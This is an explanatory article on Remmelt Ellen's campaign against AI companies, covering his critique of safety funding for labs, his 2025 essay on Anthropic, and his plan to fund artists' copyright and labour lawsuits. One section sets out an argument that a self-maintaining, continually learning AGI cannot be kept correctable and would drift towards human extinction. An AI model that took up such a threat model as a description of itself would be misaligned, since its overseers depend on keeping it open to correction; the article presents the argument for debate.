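# Remmelt Ellen's campaign against AI companies and his alliance with artists

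## Why Ellen turned from AI safety organising to opposing AI companies

Remmelt Ellen is an organiser and writer who wants to restrict the companies building general-purpose artificial intelligence. He backs lawsuits against them and works with artists whose pictures and texts the companies have used. In October 2024 he described himself as an organiser of Stop AI, a protest group that practises civil disobedience. Before that he worked in the movement that gave several of these companies some of their early money and staff.

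Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. According to his profile on Manifund, a site where projects raise money, Ellen co-founded its Dutch branch, EA Netherlands. He also helped launch AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams try out research on making advanced AI safe. The camp is part of what the field calls the AI safety community, the researchers, organisers and funders who worry mainly about catastrophe or extinction from advanced AI. They most fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of the economically valuable work that humans do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all trying to build AGI, largely by scaling, which Ellen wants to restrict. Scaling means training and selling ever larger models with more data, computing power and money.

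He never left the camp, and on a June 2026 copy of the same profile he calls himself its coordinator for "Stop/Pause" projects and says he runs the programme with Robert Kralisch. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, from August 2024, he explained that he accepts projects that have a well-defined aim of helping to pause or stop AI and that respect other communities' concerns about it. The organisers have repeatedly asked private donors to make up for missing grants. On the forum LessWrong, Ellen published a funding case for the eleventh camp in December 2024 and, a month later, a post titled "We don't want to post again 'This might be the last AI Safety Camp'".

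Ellen writes on his profile at the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement, that he is no longer part of EA because of its "overreaches", though he still posts there about AI. In a longer version of the note, he says that leading people in EA ran technocratic projects that could go ruinously wrong, and that its philosophy prioritised influencing consequences over enabling people to choose together. He adds that the culture led members to push both on outsiders without listening to them closely enough. These complaints are about who gets to decide, and they partly explain why he later looked for allies among people the safety community had rarely consulted.

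### The argument that AGI cannot stay safe

Ellen takes the technical part of his case from Forrest Landry, whose arguments he says he has tried to summarise more than ten times. The argument concerns an AI system that keeps learning and can maintain and manufacture its own parts. Whatever the system does changes its surroundings, which alter the system in turn. To keep it safe, some mechanism would have to track these effects and correct the harmful ones before they accumulate. Ellen and Landry hold that no mechanism built into the system could keep up, so nobody could soundly guarantee, even to an acceptable probability, that it would not cause human extinction over hundreds of years. They also make the stronger claim that such a system would, in the long run, converge on changes to the planet that humans cannot survive.

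Other safety researchers have mostly not been persuaded. One of them, Thomas Kwa, cited a harsh verdict on the argument by Paul Christiano, who led the work on training AI from human feedback. In a discussion of the camp's funding, another critic said, without great confidence, that recent editions had got worse under Ellen's influence. A fellow organiser replied that Ellen had not so far accepted a project the organiser would have rejected. The most useful objection to the argument itself came from a commenter who pointed out that language models reliably learn grammar, even though nobody can guarantee that they will. Ellen replied that developers can make a language model accept correction, but that no algorithm will make a fully autonomous system keep accepting it. The grammar example shows that a missing guarantee is a poor reason to expect failure. It doesn't address the claim about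 convergence, but that claim needs a proof other researchers can check.

Ellen has said that his case for restricting companies holds whether control is impossible or merely very hard. He seems right, because even if control is only very hard, a company that scales quickly will still outpace the people trying to make its models safe. Most of what follows requires only this weaker premise.

### Money and staff for the companies

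By 2023 some of the safety community's funders had doubts about what they had funded. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had put more than $100 million into over a hundred start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, hoping to steer AI towards safety by displacing investors who did not care about it. "Plan A failed," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that April.

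In July 2023, Ellen questioned the AI safety community's support for AI companies in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* He listed early investments in DeepMind by Tallinn and Elon Musk, and a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder close to EA. He also listed investments in Anthropic by Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the crypto exchange FTX, which invested $500 million. A second list covered indirect help, such as job recommendations, conferences where founders met their backers, and research training at his own AI Safety Camp.

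Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended the OpenAI grant as quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. It bought a seat on OpenAI's board, and he thought the resulting influence had made the company take alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) more seriously. He wrote that if the grant had sped up the race by 0.001 per cent and made OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, that would be a wonderful trade. But he thought the true speed-up was far larger. He estimated that people with EA motives working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though he did not hold the grant responsible for most of them being there. He therefore accepted a good part of Ellen's factual premise, but they still disagreed about whether influence inside the company was worth the time lost.

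Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy's side of the grant, expressed a similar view in an interview that a commenter quoted under the post. He said it was bad that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force overall and called the question highly debatable.

Ellen turned from funding to staff in February 2024, with *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024). He gave four reasons. First, safety researchers cannot invent general methods of containment as fast as their colleagues make models bigger and connect them to more of the world. Second, techniques for inspecting or aligning a model help a company sell it, and a paper on dangerous capabilities can give other engineers ideas. Third, competition changes what a company wants from its staff, who must then do research they never signed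 up for or be fired. Fourth, a visible safety team helps the company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians, which Ellen calls safety-washing.

The philosopher Derek Shiller doubted that safety jobs at the companies were as ceremonial as Ellen implied, and thought some people should take them even if they were. He argued that staff learn what is going on, that engineers who eat lunch every day with a worried colleague may worry more themselves, and that employees can blow the whistle, which outsiders can't. Ellen called whistleblowing the crux. He said that if safety staff did expose malpractice, he would have some hope that their presence was a net good, and he offered to help anyone who wanted to try. He listed the copying of copyrighted and personal data and the treatment of low-paid data workers among the things worth exposing. He told potential whistleblowers not to wait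 for a dependable sign of extinction risk, because by then it would be too late.

He also published a complaint he had sent nine months earlier to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of EA. Its job board advertised posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as handpicked for tackling the world's most pressing problems, including some in IT support and product engineering. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. The organisation removed one engineering post after the private complaint and another role after the public one. It also restored links it had accidentally deleted to an article on the case for and against such work. People still went to work for these companies, including Joe Carlsmith, who had led a team at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of advanced AI and later moved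 to Anthropic.

### The 2025 essay on Anthropic

Ellen makes his case most fully in a September 2025 essay about Anthropic, which a group of researchers founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, saying they would put safety first. He argues that its leading researchers acted from the start as "moderate accelerationists". When a reader complained that the label was undefined, he explained that they had chosen courses of action that greatly sped up AI or locked it in, while offering flawed safety reasons. He criticises their actions but accepts that they were sincerely worried. He warns readers that the essay is not a balanced analysis, saying that Anthropic's staff already make their own case on the forums and he wanted to supply the case against. He sets out five courses of action.

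**Scaling GPT at OpenAI.** Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. Most of Ellen's evidence here comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. In Hao's account, Amodei turned to language models partly for safety, because he wanted a model that could take in human feedback about values and the existing one was too weak. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues preferred to grow in smaller steps. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible and then hold back the release, so that it could use its lead to work on safety. Instead, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers in June 2020, and Amodei apparently felt that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had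 misled him.

Ellen adds that the group published its recipe for scaling, so competitors could read it. In January 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan and other later founders of Anthropic released a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, data and computing power. He contrasts this with a 2021 paper about how big is too big for a language model, which Timnit Gebru worked on while at Google. Google forced her out over it. Gebru belongs to the AI ethics community, researchers and advocates concerned mainly with harms AI does now, such as exploitation, discrimination and the unlicensed use of people's work. Ellen argues that these critics opposed scaling at the critical time, while people who feared extinction were doing the scaling.

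Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. Google had invented the transformer, the model design behind ChatGPT, but its research head Jeff Dean could not get the company to pool its computing power into one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed its executives. Chinese companies also held back their money until then. OpenAI had to win over Bill Gates to get its first $1 billion from Microsoft, and did so in April 2019 by demonstrating an enlarged GPT-2.

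Much of the essay depends on this guess, which nobody can test. Hao's reporting supports one half of it well, since the other companies clearly hesitated, but gives weaker support for attributing the speed-up to Amodei's circle. Hao credits OpenAI's billionaire backing, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, and Ellen notes that Ilya Sutskever, who did not join Anthropic, officially directed the scaling. Hao also reports that researchers at DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies took up larger models after GPT-3, two years before ChatGPT. The delay Ellen imagines could be real but shorter than he thinks.

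Ellen disputes two other justifications from the period. One was that OpenAI should build the most capable models first so that it could make them safe. Ellen says that in practice this produced fairly superficial fine-tuning that customers and regulators would have forced on any company. The other was "hardware overhang", the worry that if AI research goes slowly while chips keep improving, someone will later be able to leap ahead suddenly. Ellen argues that buying chips makes the overhang worse, because Nvidia responds to demand by producing more.

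**Founding a competitor.** In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that it had held back its first Claude model in 2022. A month later the press obtained its pitch to investors for a model ten times more capable than the best then available, which would cost $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic then led on particular features, releasing a model in July 2023 that could take in about 75,000 words at a time and an early agent in October 2024 that operated a computer by itself. Ellen concedes that none of this was a major advance on the state of the art and that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, but writes that "'less reckless' is still reckless." He also finds no independent safety expertise on the company's board.

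People still disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Moskovitz, who invested in the company, and the writer Gwern Branwen both say Amodei told them privately that it would not push the frontier of capabilities. Some Anthropic employees reply that this described the company's priorities at the time and was never a commitment. Outsiders can't determine which account is right, but investors and recruits evidently acted on the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier.

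**Lobbying for light rules.** Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, and Anthropic itself decides when a model has crossed a line. Ellen complains that other industries already have stricter methods, such as approving a product for a stated use before anyone may sell it, and that Anthropic promoted a weaker method of its own. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the largest future models to take reasonable care against critical harms. Anthropic objected to letting the state enforce standards before any harm had happened and preferred liability afterwards. It gave the bill qualified support after legislators amended it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The record is mixed, as Ellen partly admits. The bill's supporters counted Amodei's letter to Newsom among the best developments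 of the campaign. In 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but asked that such laws be limited to transparency.

In November 2024 Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to supply its models to US defence and intelligence agencies. Amazon also invested another $4 billion in Anthropic that month, and in 2025 Anthropic won a defence contract worth $200 million. Ellen thinks a company committed to safety should refuse to build systems used to kill people. He does not show that anyone had used Claude to choose targets, and he expects Anthropic's leaders would try to avoid it. But he argues that they will know little about what happens on classified networks and now have a financial reason not to ask.

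**Choosing cheap problems.** Ellen's last charge is that Anthropic campaigns on dangers it can put off or address at little cost, such as chatbots that help make biological weapons, and plays down harms that would be expensive to fix. He points out that Amodei warns about authoritarianism in China but says little about surveillance in the United States, where the company works with Palantir. Amodei also warns about future job losses, Ellen notes, while writers and artists are losing income now. Asked about carbon emissions, Amodei said he did not know whether AI's overall effect on energy use was positive or negative. This is the weakest of the five charges because it infers a motive from a choice of topics, and a company might talk most about biological weapons because it thinks they could kill the most people. Ellen himself says he is not very confident of the explanation.

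All five charges rest on Ellen's view of what safety means. He holds that if a company cannot design a product that avoids harming people alive today, nobody has a sound reason to trust a scaled-up version with future generations. Readers who think extinction is a separate technical problem will find the last two charges beside the point, as Ellen tells them.

### What his critics answered

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who joined in 2021, replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that in his experience Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic. He said he would have quit years earlier if he thought otherwise, and that he had no time to respond in detail. He was more specific about the board, writing that a trust with no financial stake in the company has the legal power to appoint a majority of the directors. Another commenter answered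 that the trust had made little use of this power. Without a list of errors, Hao's account remains the best public evidence for the early history, but Ellen relies very heavily on one book.

Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, replied that he thought the founders would have raised the same money from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. Ellen accepted that this was plausible, but still thought that investing signals approval and makes it harder to criticise a company later. Tallinn agreed that the signal had made him hesitate. The claim about money is therefore weaker than it looked in 2023, at least for Anthropic, while the claims about staff and goodwill hold up better.

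The broadest objection was that the world is safer if people who fear AI are the ones building it. A commenter argued that if everyone who worries about extinction refuses to work on capabilities, the remaining researchers will be those who worry least, and little time will be gained. The same commenter granted that GPT-3 had sped up AI development with no direct safety benefit, but preferred language models to arrive early, while chips were still scarce, so that later progress would be more gradual. Ellen pointed again to the chip factories that the boom had paid for. He admitted that he did not know how to model the whole effect soundly, and the commenter probably did not either.

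Another commenter argued that anyone doing safety work is probably doing good, and that campaigners should not drive such people away, because doubling spending on AI safety is far easier than noticeably reducing investment in AI. Companies were investing more than $600 billion a year in AI, by Ellen's own figure, while spending on safety was less than $0.2 billion. The argument is strong as advice to a researcher choosing a job today, but weaker when applied to the past, because in 2019 the field was small enough for one team to change its direction. It also depends on safety work adding nothing to capabilities, which Ellen had denied in 2024.

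Events in 2026 have given both sides new arguments. In February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Ellen had predicted this kind of retreat when he wrote that the company could change its internal policy at any time. Hatfield-Dodds defends the new policy as a better response because governments have done less than he hoped and several competitors have made only minimal safety commitments. Later in the year an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. According to Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Even if Ellen accepted that estimate, he and Hubinger could still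 disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and more than a thousand people signed within a week. Ellen's complaint on the forums a year earlier had become respectable, but the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, and they can hardly all have shared his reasons. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed giving the US government power to block risky training runs and to make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build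 the next one. He still opposes a general pause, but the proposal goes well beyond the transparency rules he asked for in 2025, which counts against Ellen's portrayal of Anthropic as lobbying only for minimal regulation.

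## The argument for restricting AI companies through lawsuits

In 2023, two years before his essay on Anthropic, Ellen asked donors on Manifund to fund a new organisation that would help people harmed by AI companies sue them. He had settled on lawsuits as a way to restrict the companies from outside. That September he developed the argument on the EA Forum, where he described a plan to support creatives, such as artists, writers, photographers and voice actors, whose work the companies use to train models. When GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 were the current models, someone had already asked on LessWrong whether to fund artists' suits against OpenAI, much as the investor Peter Thiel had funded suits against the gossip site Gawker.

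Ellen's two texts together make an argument with five premises:

1. Research on controlling AI lags far behind the companies' scaling.
2. Slowing the companies would give researchers time to catch up, or to find out that control is impossible.
3. The companies already do concrete harm that breaks existing laws.
4. Courts can stop them without new laws or international agreements.
5. Stopping these harms also blocks paths to extinction.

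He concludes that people who fear extinction should pay for lawsuits by people with more immediate complaints.

### Buying time

To support his claim about the lag, Ellen says that most researchers who have studied the control problem for a decade or more believe a thorough solution would take many decades at the current pace. He cites Nate Soares, who argues that some of the work has to happen one step at a time, so hiring more people would not finish it much sooner. Ellen is summarizing expert opinion informally and gives no count, but most people in the AI safety community would agree that the lag exists.

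They disagreed more about the downsides of slowing the companies down. One commenter warned that nuisance suits would alienate sympathetic insiders and convince them that the safety community was acting in bad faith. The commenter was happy with protests and lobbying for a moratorium, and would have accepted the damage if the suits were likely to save everyone, but expected them to be a minor nuisance. Ellen replied that good relationships had mostly helped the companies scale. He pointed to animal welfare groups, which draft binding commitments for companies and increase public pressure while they negotiate. The commenter then agreed that the community had relied too much on influence from inside, and wanted to combine it with outside pressure.

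On Manifund, a commenter, J C, asked how suing someone could cause less conflict than working with them. Ellen answered that companies treat lawsuits as ordinary business, and he considered some conflict with them inevitable. He hoped to reduce conflict between the safety community and groups such as artists and AI ethics researchers, who resent how much money the safety community has and how little of it goes to present harms. He is probably right that no company will close its safety team because an illustrator has sued it, but a researcher who depends on the company's goodwill has more to lose if safety donors are openly paying the illustrator's lawyers.

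Critics of the earlier LessWrong proposal had argued that lawsuits would slow only the companies that courts could reach. Developers in countries with less respect for copyright would gain on those companies, and rich companies could buy data that poorer ones could not afford. Delaying the leading companies would still give researchers some time, but less than the length of the delay.

### Harms that already break the law

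Ellen prefers to target present harms because a plaintiff can prove them. A judge can ask who was harmed, how, and whether the defendant caused it, but nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened. His Manifund proposal had three targets, and in September he added a fourth, exploited work.

| What he wants restricted | Who is harmed | Law he would use |
|---|---|---|
| Data taken without consent | Creatives, and people whose personal data the companies collect | Copyright, privacy law, and laws against sharing images of child abuse |
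| Exploited work | Underpaid or misled workers | Employment and whistleblowing law |
| Harmful uses | People hurt by careless or deceptive products | Tort (civil claims for injury), false advertising and product safety law |
| Polluting computing power | People living near mines, chip factories and data centres | Environmental regulation |

Ellen put lawsuits over data first, largely for practical reasons. By his count, more than 25 organisations already represented people whose data the companies had taken, and he thought breaches of copyright, privacy and work contracts were fairly easy to establish. Lawsuits over harmful uses would come next. Liability for those is harder to prove, partly because other developers build on a company's model under its terms of service, and he wanted advice from product safety engineers first. He expected climate litigators to need years to turn to AI hardware.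 A company also needs data before it can train a model, so a court order against copying takes effect earlier than one against a harmful product.

Plaintiffs still have to show what a company copied. According to *anthropic sued for copying books to train claude*, a post on the EA Forum, the writers who sued Anthropic had a stronger case than most because they could identify their books in a dataset the company had acknowledged using. The post therefore recommends that readers who want more such suits campaign for rules requiring companies to disclose their training data.

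Ellen was too confident that existing law forbids the copying. He wrote that commercial text and data mining is illegal in the European Union, citing its 2019 copyright directive. But the directive allows companies to mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved that right. In the United States the companies rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Ellen himself quoted a prediction market that gave only a 24 per cent chance that US copyright would make generative AI trained on crawled art illegal in 2027.

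Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts had still not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use by November 2026. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that it is. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which sides with rights holders, told the judge in the OpenAI cases that training is not fair use and that knowingly taking pirated copies should count heavily against a company. A plaintiff may do better by challenging how the company obtained its copies than by challenging the training itself.

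### Courts compared with regulators

Risk-based regulation asks companies or agencies to assess a technology's dangers and reduce them in advance. Ellen objects that the companies end up doing much of the assessing. He cites OpenAI's lobbying against classing GPT as "high risk", Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and what he considers the subtle capture of the British government's AI safety work.

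Ellen takes much of the theory from Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). Kaminski argues that risk regulation typically assumes people will adopt a technology despite its harms. It works poorly for harms that nobody can measure and often leaves victims without compensation. It also lacks the feedback that liability provides, where regulators learn from each new case. Regulators can try to make up for this by adjusting their rules as they go, but that gives companies more chances to influence them.

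Kaminski does not recommend relying on lawsuits alone, however. She sees good reasons for at least some risk regulation, and explains why liability is hard to apply to AI. Plaintiffs can rarely prove what caused a harm inside an opaque system, programmers may not have foreseen it, and expert evidence is expensive. Many harms are also too small or too delayed for one person to sue over. Copyright suits avoid several of these problems because the alleged wrong is the copying, so the plaintiff need not explain everything the model did afterwards. Suits over harmful uses face nearly all of them, which is another reason to begin with suits over data.

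Ellen approvingly quotes her examples of stricter regulators, those for medicines and nuclear reactors, which keep a product off the market until its maker has shown it to be safe enough. He therefore objects to weak regulation that companies help to write. A commenter doubted that weak rules could do harm, since almost nothing restricted scaling in 2023. Ellen replied that weak rules should be compared with the rules governments would otherwise adopt. He would count it as a loss if companies steered governments towards rules that looked respectable but allowed reckless scaling.

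He also thought lobbying would not affect lawsuits, because a company in court can only try to win its case. But governments can intervene in court. In 2026 the US Justice Department told the court hearing the OpenAI cases that training is fair use and a matter of national security (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). The judge can disagree, but the plaintiffs now have to answer the federal government's arguments as well as OpenAI's.

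The same commenter warned that losing a case can set a harmful precedent. They argued that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had weakened the agency by losing suits against technology companies and leaving precedents that restricted it. Ellen agreed, calling this a strong point. He had already listed the danger on Manifund, adding that a dismissal might prevent the same group from suing the company again. He cited the artists' suit over the image generator Stable Diffusion as poorly prepared because it contained technical mistakes, such as calling the model's outputs "mosaics". He wanted to prepare a European case more carefully, and noted that European judges consider earlier decisions even when these do not bind them.

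Careful preparation protects only the cases Ellen can influence, and any plaintiff can file first. A news agency's suit produced India's first decision on AI training, which *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. A ruling confined to the facts of its case does less damage if the artists lose, but it also helps other plaintiffs less if the artists win. US judges limited two early decisions in this way, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

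Another commenter welcomed the lawsuits but thought they would be far too slow if AGI was near, because companies could appeal until it no longer mattered. The commenter offered to contribute if any case was likely to finish within six to twelve months, but wanted most resources to go into an indefinite global pause. Governments would limit the computing power and data that companies may use for training, then agree on treaties to stop others from going ahead. The commenter thought passing such laws would be no harder than bringing down OpenAI in court, and possibly quicker.

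Ellen said he would welcome an indefinite pause but could see no way to get from signatures and good tweets to an enforced one. He pointed out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty took from 1946 to 1968, even though people could see pictures of the bombs. A lawsuit, by contrast, involves only a few parties and follows an established procedure, and campaigners can run many at once.

Each of them was right to criticize the other's approach. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and three years later the parties were still asking the judge to decide on fair use without a trial, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Running suits in parallel does not make any one of them finish sooner. Governments have not imposed a global pause, and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal, the subject of Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan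 to stop the AI industry*, has not become law. A donor could sensibly fund both lawsuits and a campaign for a pause, since even a modest delay from the courts would give the campaign more time.

### The coal-plant model

Ellen's model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. He wrote that while Congress argued about the climate, the group sued coal plant after coal plant over whatever violations it could find, and kept coal from expanding under the first Trump administration. Green Living Guy's *War On Coal Plants Is Real, And Here's Who's Winning* (2015) describes how the campaign also pressured regulators and organised local opposition.

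It was helped by market conditions. Fracking had made natural gas plentiful and renewable energy was getting cheaper, so coal was already in trouble. On its *Beyond Coal* page, the group says it expects "grassroots pressure combined with economic realities" to end the use of fossil fuels. Market conditions favor AI companies, however. A delay may close a coal plant that barely makes money, but a company with eager investors can afford to wait for a verdict.

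The campaign's later history is less encouraging. In May 2025 the US energy department ordered the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan to stay open past its retirement date, and it had renewed the order four times by the following May, according to CleanTechnica's *In Court, Sierra Club & Earthjustice Argue Against the Illegal Coal Plant* (2026). The department also kept a plant in Indiana running against its owner's wishes. The Sierra Club has continued to sue, but its *Beyond Coal 2025* (2025) also reports that utilities want to delay closing coal plants to supply data centres, whose electricity demand nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025. A determined government can evidently keep an industry going during lawsuits.

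Data centres are more like coal plants than training data is, because each one needs a site and its neighbours can fight it separately. MediaJustice's *cracking the ai empire* treats every community that opposes a data centre as part of a bloc against the whole industry. Local opposition has come sooner than Ellen expected when he put computing power last, though much of it takes place through planning meetings and protests rather than lawsuits.

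### From present harms to extinction

Several readers complained that these lawsuits do not aim to prevent extinction. One commenter answered with an analogy that Ellen praised. In it, an environmental group wants to stop a coal plant because of its carbon emissions, while local people are suing because the developer skipped planning permission and the plant will spoil their view. Moving the plant would satisfy the locals but not help the climate. The commenter argued that the group would still be foolish not to help them, because the suit uses up the developer's money and time and damages its reputation, and new sites are hard to find. The locals also do most of the work and may come to support the group's cause.

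The analogy is good, but it depends on new sites being scarce. AI companies can do the equivalent of moving the plant by paying creatives. The commenter who wanted a global pause noted that royalties or a universal basic income might satisfy creatives without making anyone safer from extinction. Ellen thought such an income politically unrealistic, and said that the creatives he talked to wanted companies to ask for consent as well as pay. But an artist can consent for a fee, and the company can then lawfully train on the work. The wider alliance may be fragile too. *Understanding AI* doubts that the groups hostile to AI can unite, because they disagree about what the threat is.

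Labour and environmental law have a weaker connection to extinction. The commenter who raised precedents observed that AI companies pay their own staff well and that a model running on nuclear power is no less dangerous than one running on coal. Ellen agreed about the power source but said the companies also rely on many more outsourced data workers, who are underpaid. Some of these workers have since sued. Clarkson Law Firm's *ai taskers and trainers* describes class actions in California alleging that companies wrongly treated them as contractors and denied them minimum wages and overtime. If they win, they will get money they are owed and labelling data will cost more, but that alone seems unlikely to prevent a catastrophe.

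The commenter also argued that laws that apply only after harm has occurred are poorly suited to AI if it might become dangerous suddenly, perhaps before its release. Ellen accepted the reasoning but not the premise, since he expects danger to build up as a system interacts with the world. Anyone who does expect a sudden change should expect little protection from lawsuits over harmful uses, but lawsuits over data would still matter to them because these can be brought against a company during training.

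Even there, a company might find other data. A commenter asked Ellen about a Microsoft paper on a small model trained mostly on machine-written textbooks. Ellen said he lacked the expertise to judge it, but he supposed that licensed textbooks could produce a fairly good chatbot. He doubted that a model could match ChatGPT's range without learning from news and ordinary social situations. Text written by an older model may pass on some of that range, because the older model learned from scraped data. Training on such text also makes the original copying harder to trace. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) includes synthetic data among the technologies that companies use to influence how the law applies to them.

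A reader of the earlier LessWrong proposal had raised the more worrying possibility that a strict limit on scraped data could push companies towards agents that learn by trial and error. These agents need much less human writing than models that learn by predicting text, and they may be more dangerous. Ellen's strategy therefore works best if courts restrict data while other measures restrict computing power and uses. He proposed roughly this combination, though he expected the other measures to take longer.

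### One lawsuit from filing to outcome

Suppose a group of illustrators sues an American company for copying 100,000 of their registered drawings to train a model. The company first asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the complaint misdescribes the technology or cannot show whose drawings the company copied, the judge may do so, and the company continues training as before.

If the case goes ahead, each side has to hand over documents, and the illustrators may learn what else is in the dataset. They can also ask for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the copying while the case continues, which could slow training sooner than anything else. But they must persuade the judge that they are likely to win and that money could not make up for the harm later. The second is hard to show if other artists are already selling licences.

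Many cases settle. The company pays for past copying and perhaps buys a licence. This makes training more expensive but does not slow it down unless the settlement forbids future use of the drawings.

Damages usually have the same effect. US law allows $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For these drawings, the award could range from $75 million to $3 billion, or up to $15 billion in a wilful case. A large AI company could treat the lowest figure as a cost of doing business, but the highest might frighten its investors or bankrupt a smaller competitor, which would slow training indirectly.

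The effect of a final injunction depends on its wording. If the judge forbids only outputs that reproduce the drawings, the company can add a filter. If the judge forbids further copying of these drawings, the company can leave them out of its next dataset, which would hardly delay it. Training would slow substantially if the judge ordered the company to destroy the whole dataset and the models built from it, because the company would have to collect new data and start again. US law lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies, but the company would dispute that a model is a copy, and would object to losing the whole dataset and its models over one group's drawings. It would also ask to keep using the model during an appeal, and might have replaced the model by the time the appeal ended.

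## Work with artists and the results of copyright cases

Ellen met with artists' groups before he asked anyone for money. He wrote on Manifund that in the first half of 2023 he talked with leaders of the Concept Art Association, the European Guild for AI Regulation, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Authors Guild. He also contacted Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, though there is no sign that he was involved.

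A month before posting his proposal, Ellen co-organised a Legal Actions Day in Brussels, hosted by the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. By his account, it led the head of litigation at a longtermist organisation (one concerned mainly with humanity's distant future) to decide to "probably" hire two legal experts for a month to compare ways of restricting data scraping in the EU, if a wealthy donor would pay. He said it also led him and his collaborators to begin preparing a European copyright case with the Good Lobby, a non-profit that finds lawyers willing to work for free. He was surprised that nobody had yet sued a major AI company on behalf of European creatives. One obstacle was that the EU had just introduced class actions, and only for consumers.

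His funding at AI Safety Camp had just run out, so he asked first for $40,000 to cover six months of his own work. With more money he would pay for any of these:

- $40,000 for Tony Trupia, who was suing OpenAI without a lawyer
- $45,000 to prepare a class action by data workers against OpenAI
- $45,000 to prepare the European copyright case
- $48,000 for the two legal experts, for four weeks at about $150 an hour

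The list totalled $218,000, and he thought the field could absorb millions. The only contribution mentioned under the proposal is $500, which a commenter, Kerry Vaughan, offered him outside the site. No record has surfaced of a larger grant, or of a European lawsuit resulting from the Brussels meeting. In March 2024 Ellen wrote that Legal Priorities, apparently the longtermist organisation he had in mind, was "almost funded" the year before. He also mentioned three projects with creatives, coders and lawyers outside the United States, without naming them. He had said on Manifund that he was leaving out details so that companies could not prepare a defence. That may explain why he did not describe any preparations, but it would not explain the lack of any record of a lawsuit, since filings are public.

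### Doubts about Ellen as a bridge-builder

J C, the Manifund commenter who had asked how lawsuits could reduce conflict, also doubted that Ellen was the right person to unite these communities. J C quoted his tweets, including one about "the longtermist AI con game", and thought it rude to ask the community for a salary while publicly insulting it. J C would rather have paid him to lead a protest march.

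Ellen answered that the quotations were fair and expressed his views well. He wished safety researchers had taken his concerns seriously when he raised them privately years earlier. J C said the problem was hostile wording without specific accusations, which left people nothing to discuss. Ellen then linked to more specific criticisms, and to tweets in which he had disagreed with Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of EA. Vaughan thought it set a bad precedent to hold people's public criticism against them when they need funding. J C replied that such behaviour is relevant when the person wants money to handle delicate politics.

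J C was right about the safety community. Ellen ended the exchange by saying that after more than a hundred conversations, he saw little point in trying to bridge the gap while people worried about AI risk kept to their own circles. This was at odds with his request that donors from those circles fund "bridge-building". His public quarrels with EA may have helped him with artists, since many of them already distrusted it.

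### Keeping track of the lawsuits

In March 2024, Ellen posted a list of other people's lawsuits that grew into *Fifteen Lawsuits against OpenAI*. Ten of the suits concern copyright: five by news publishers, three by writers and one each by coders and YouTubers. Two more are about privacy and one is about libel. Elon Musk and Trupia each brought one of the other two, which accuse OpenAI of betraying its mission, though Trupia's had stalled. All fifteen suits were American. Ellen described the European Guild for AI Regulation as making progress but seriously short of money.

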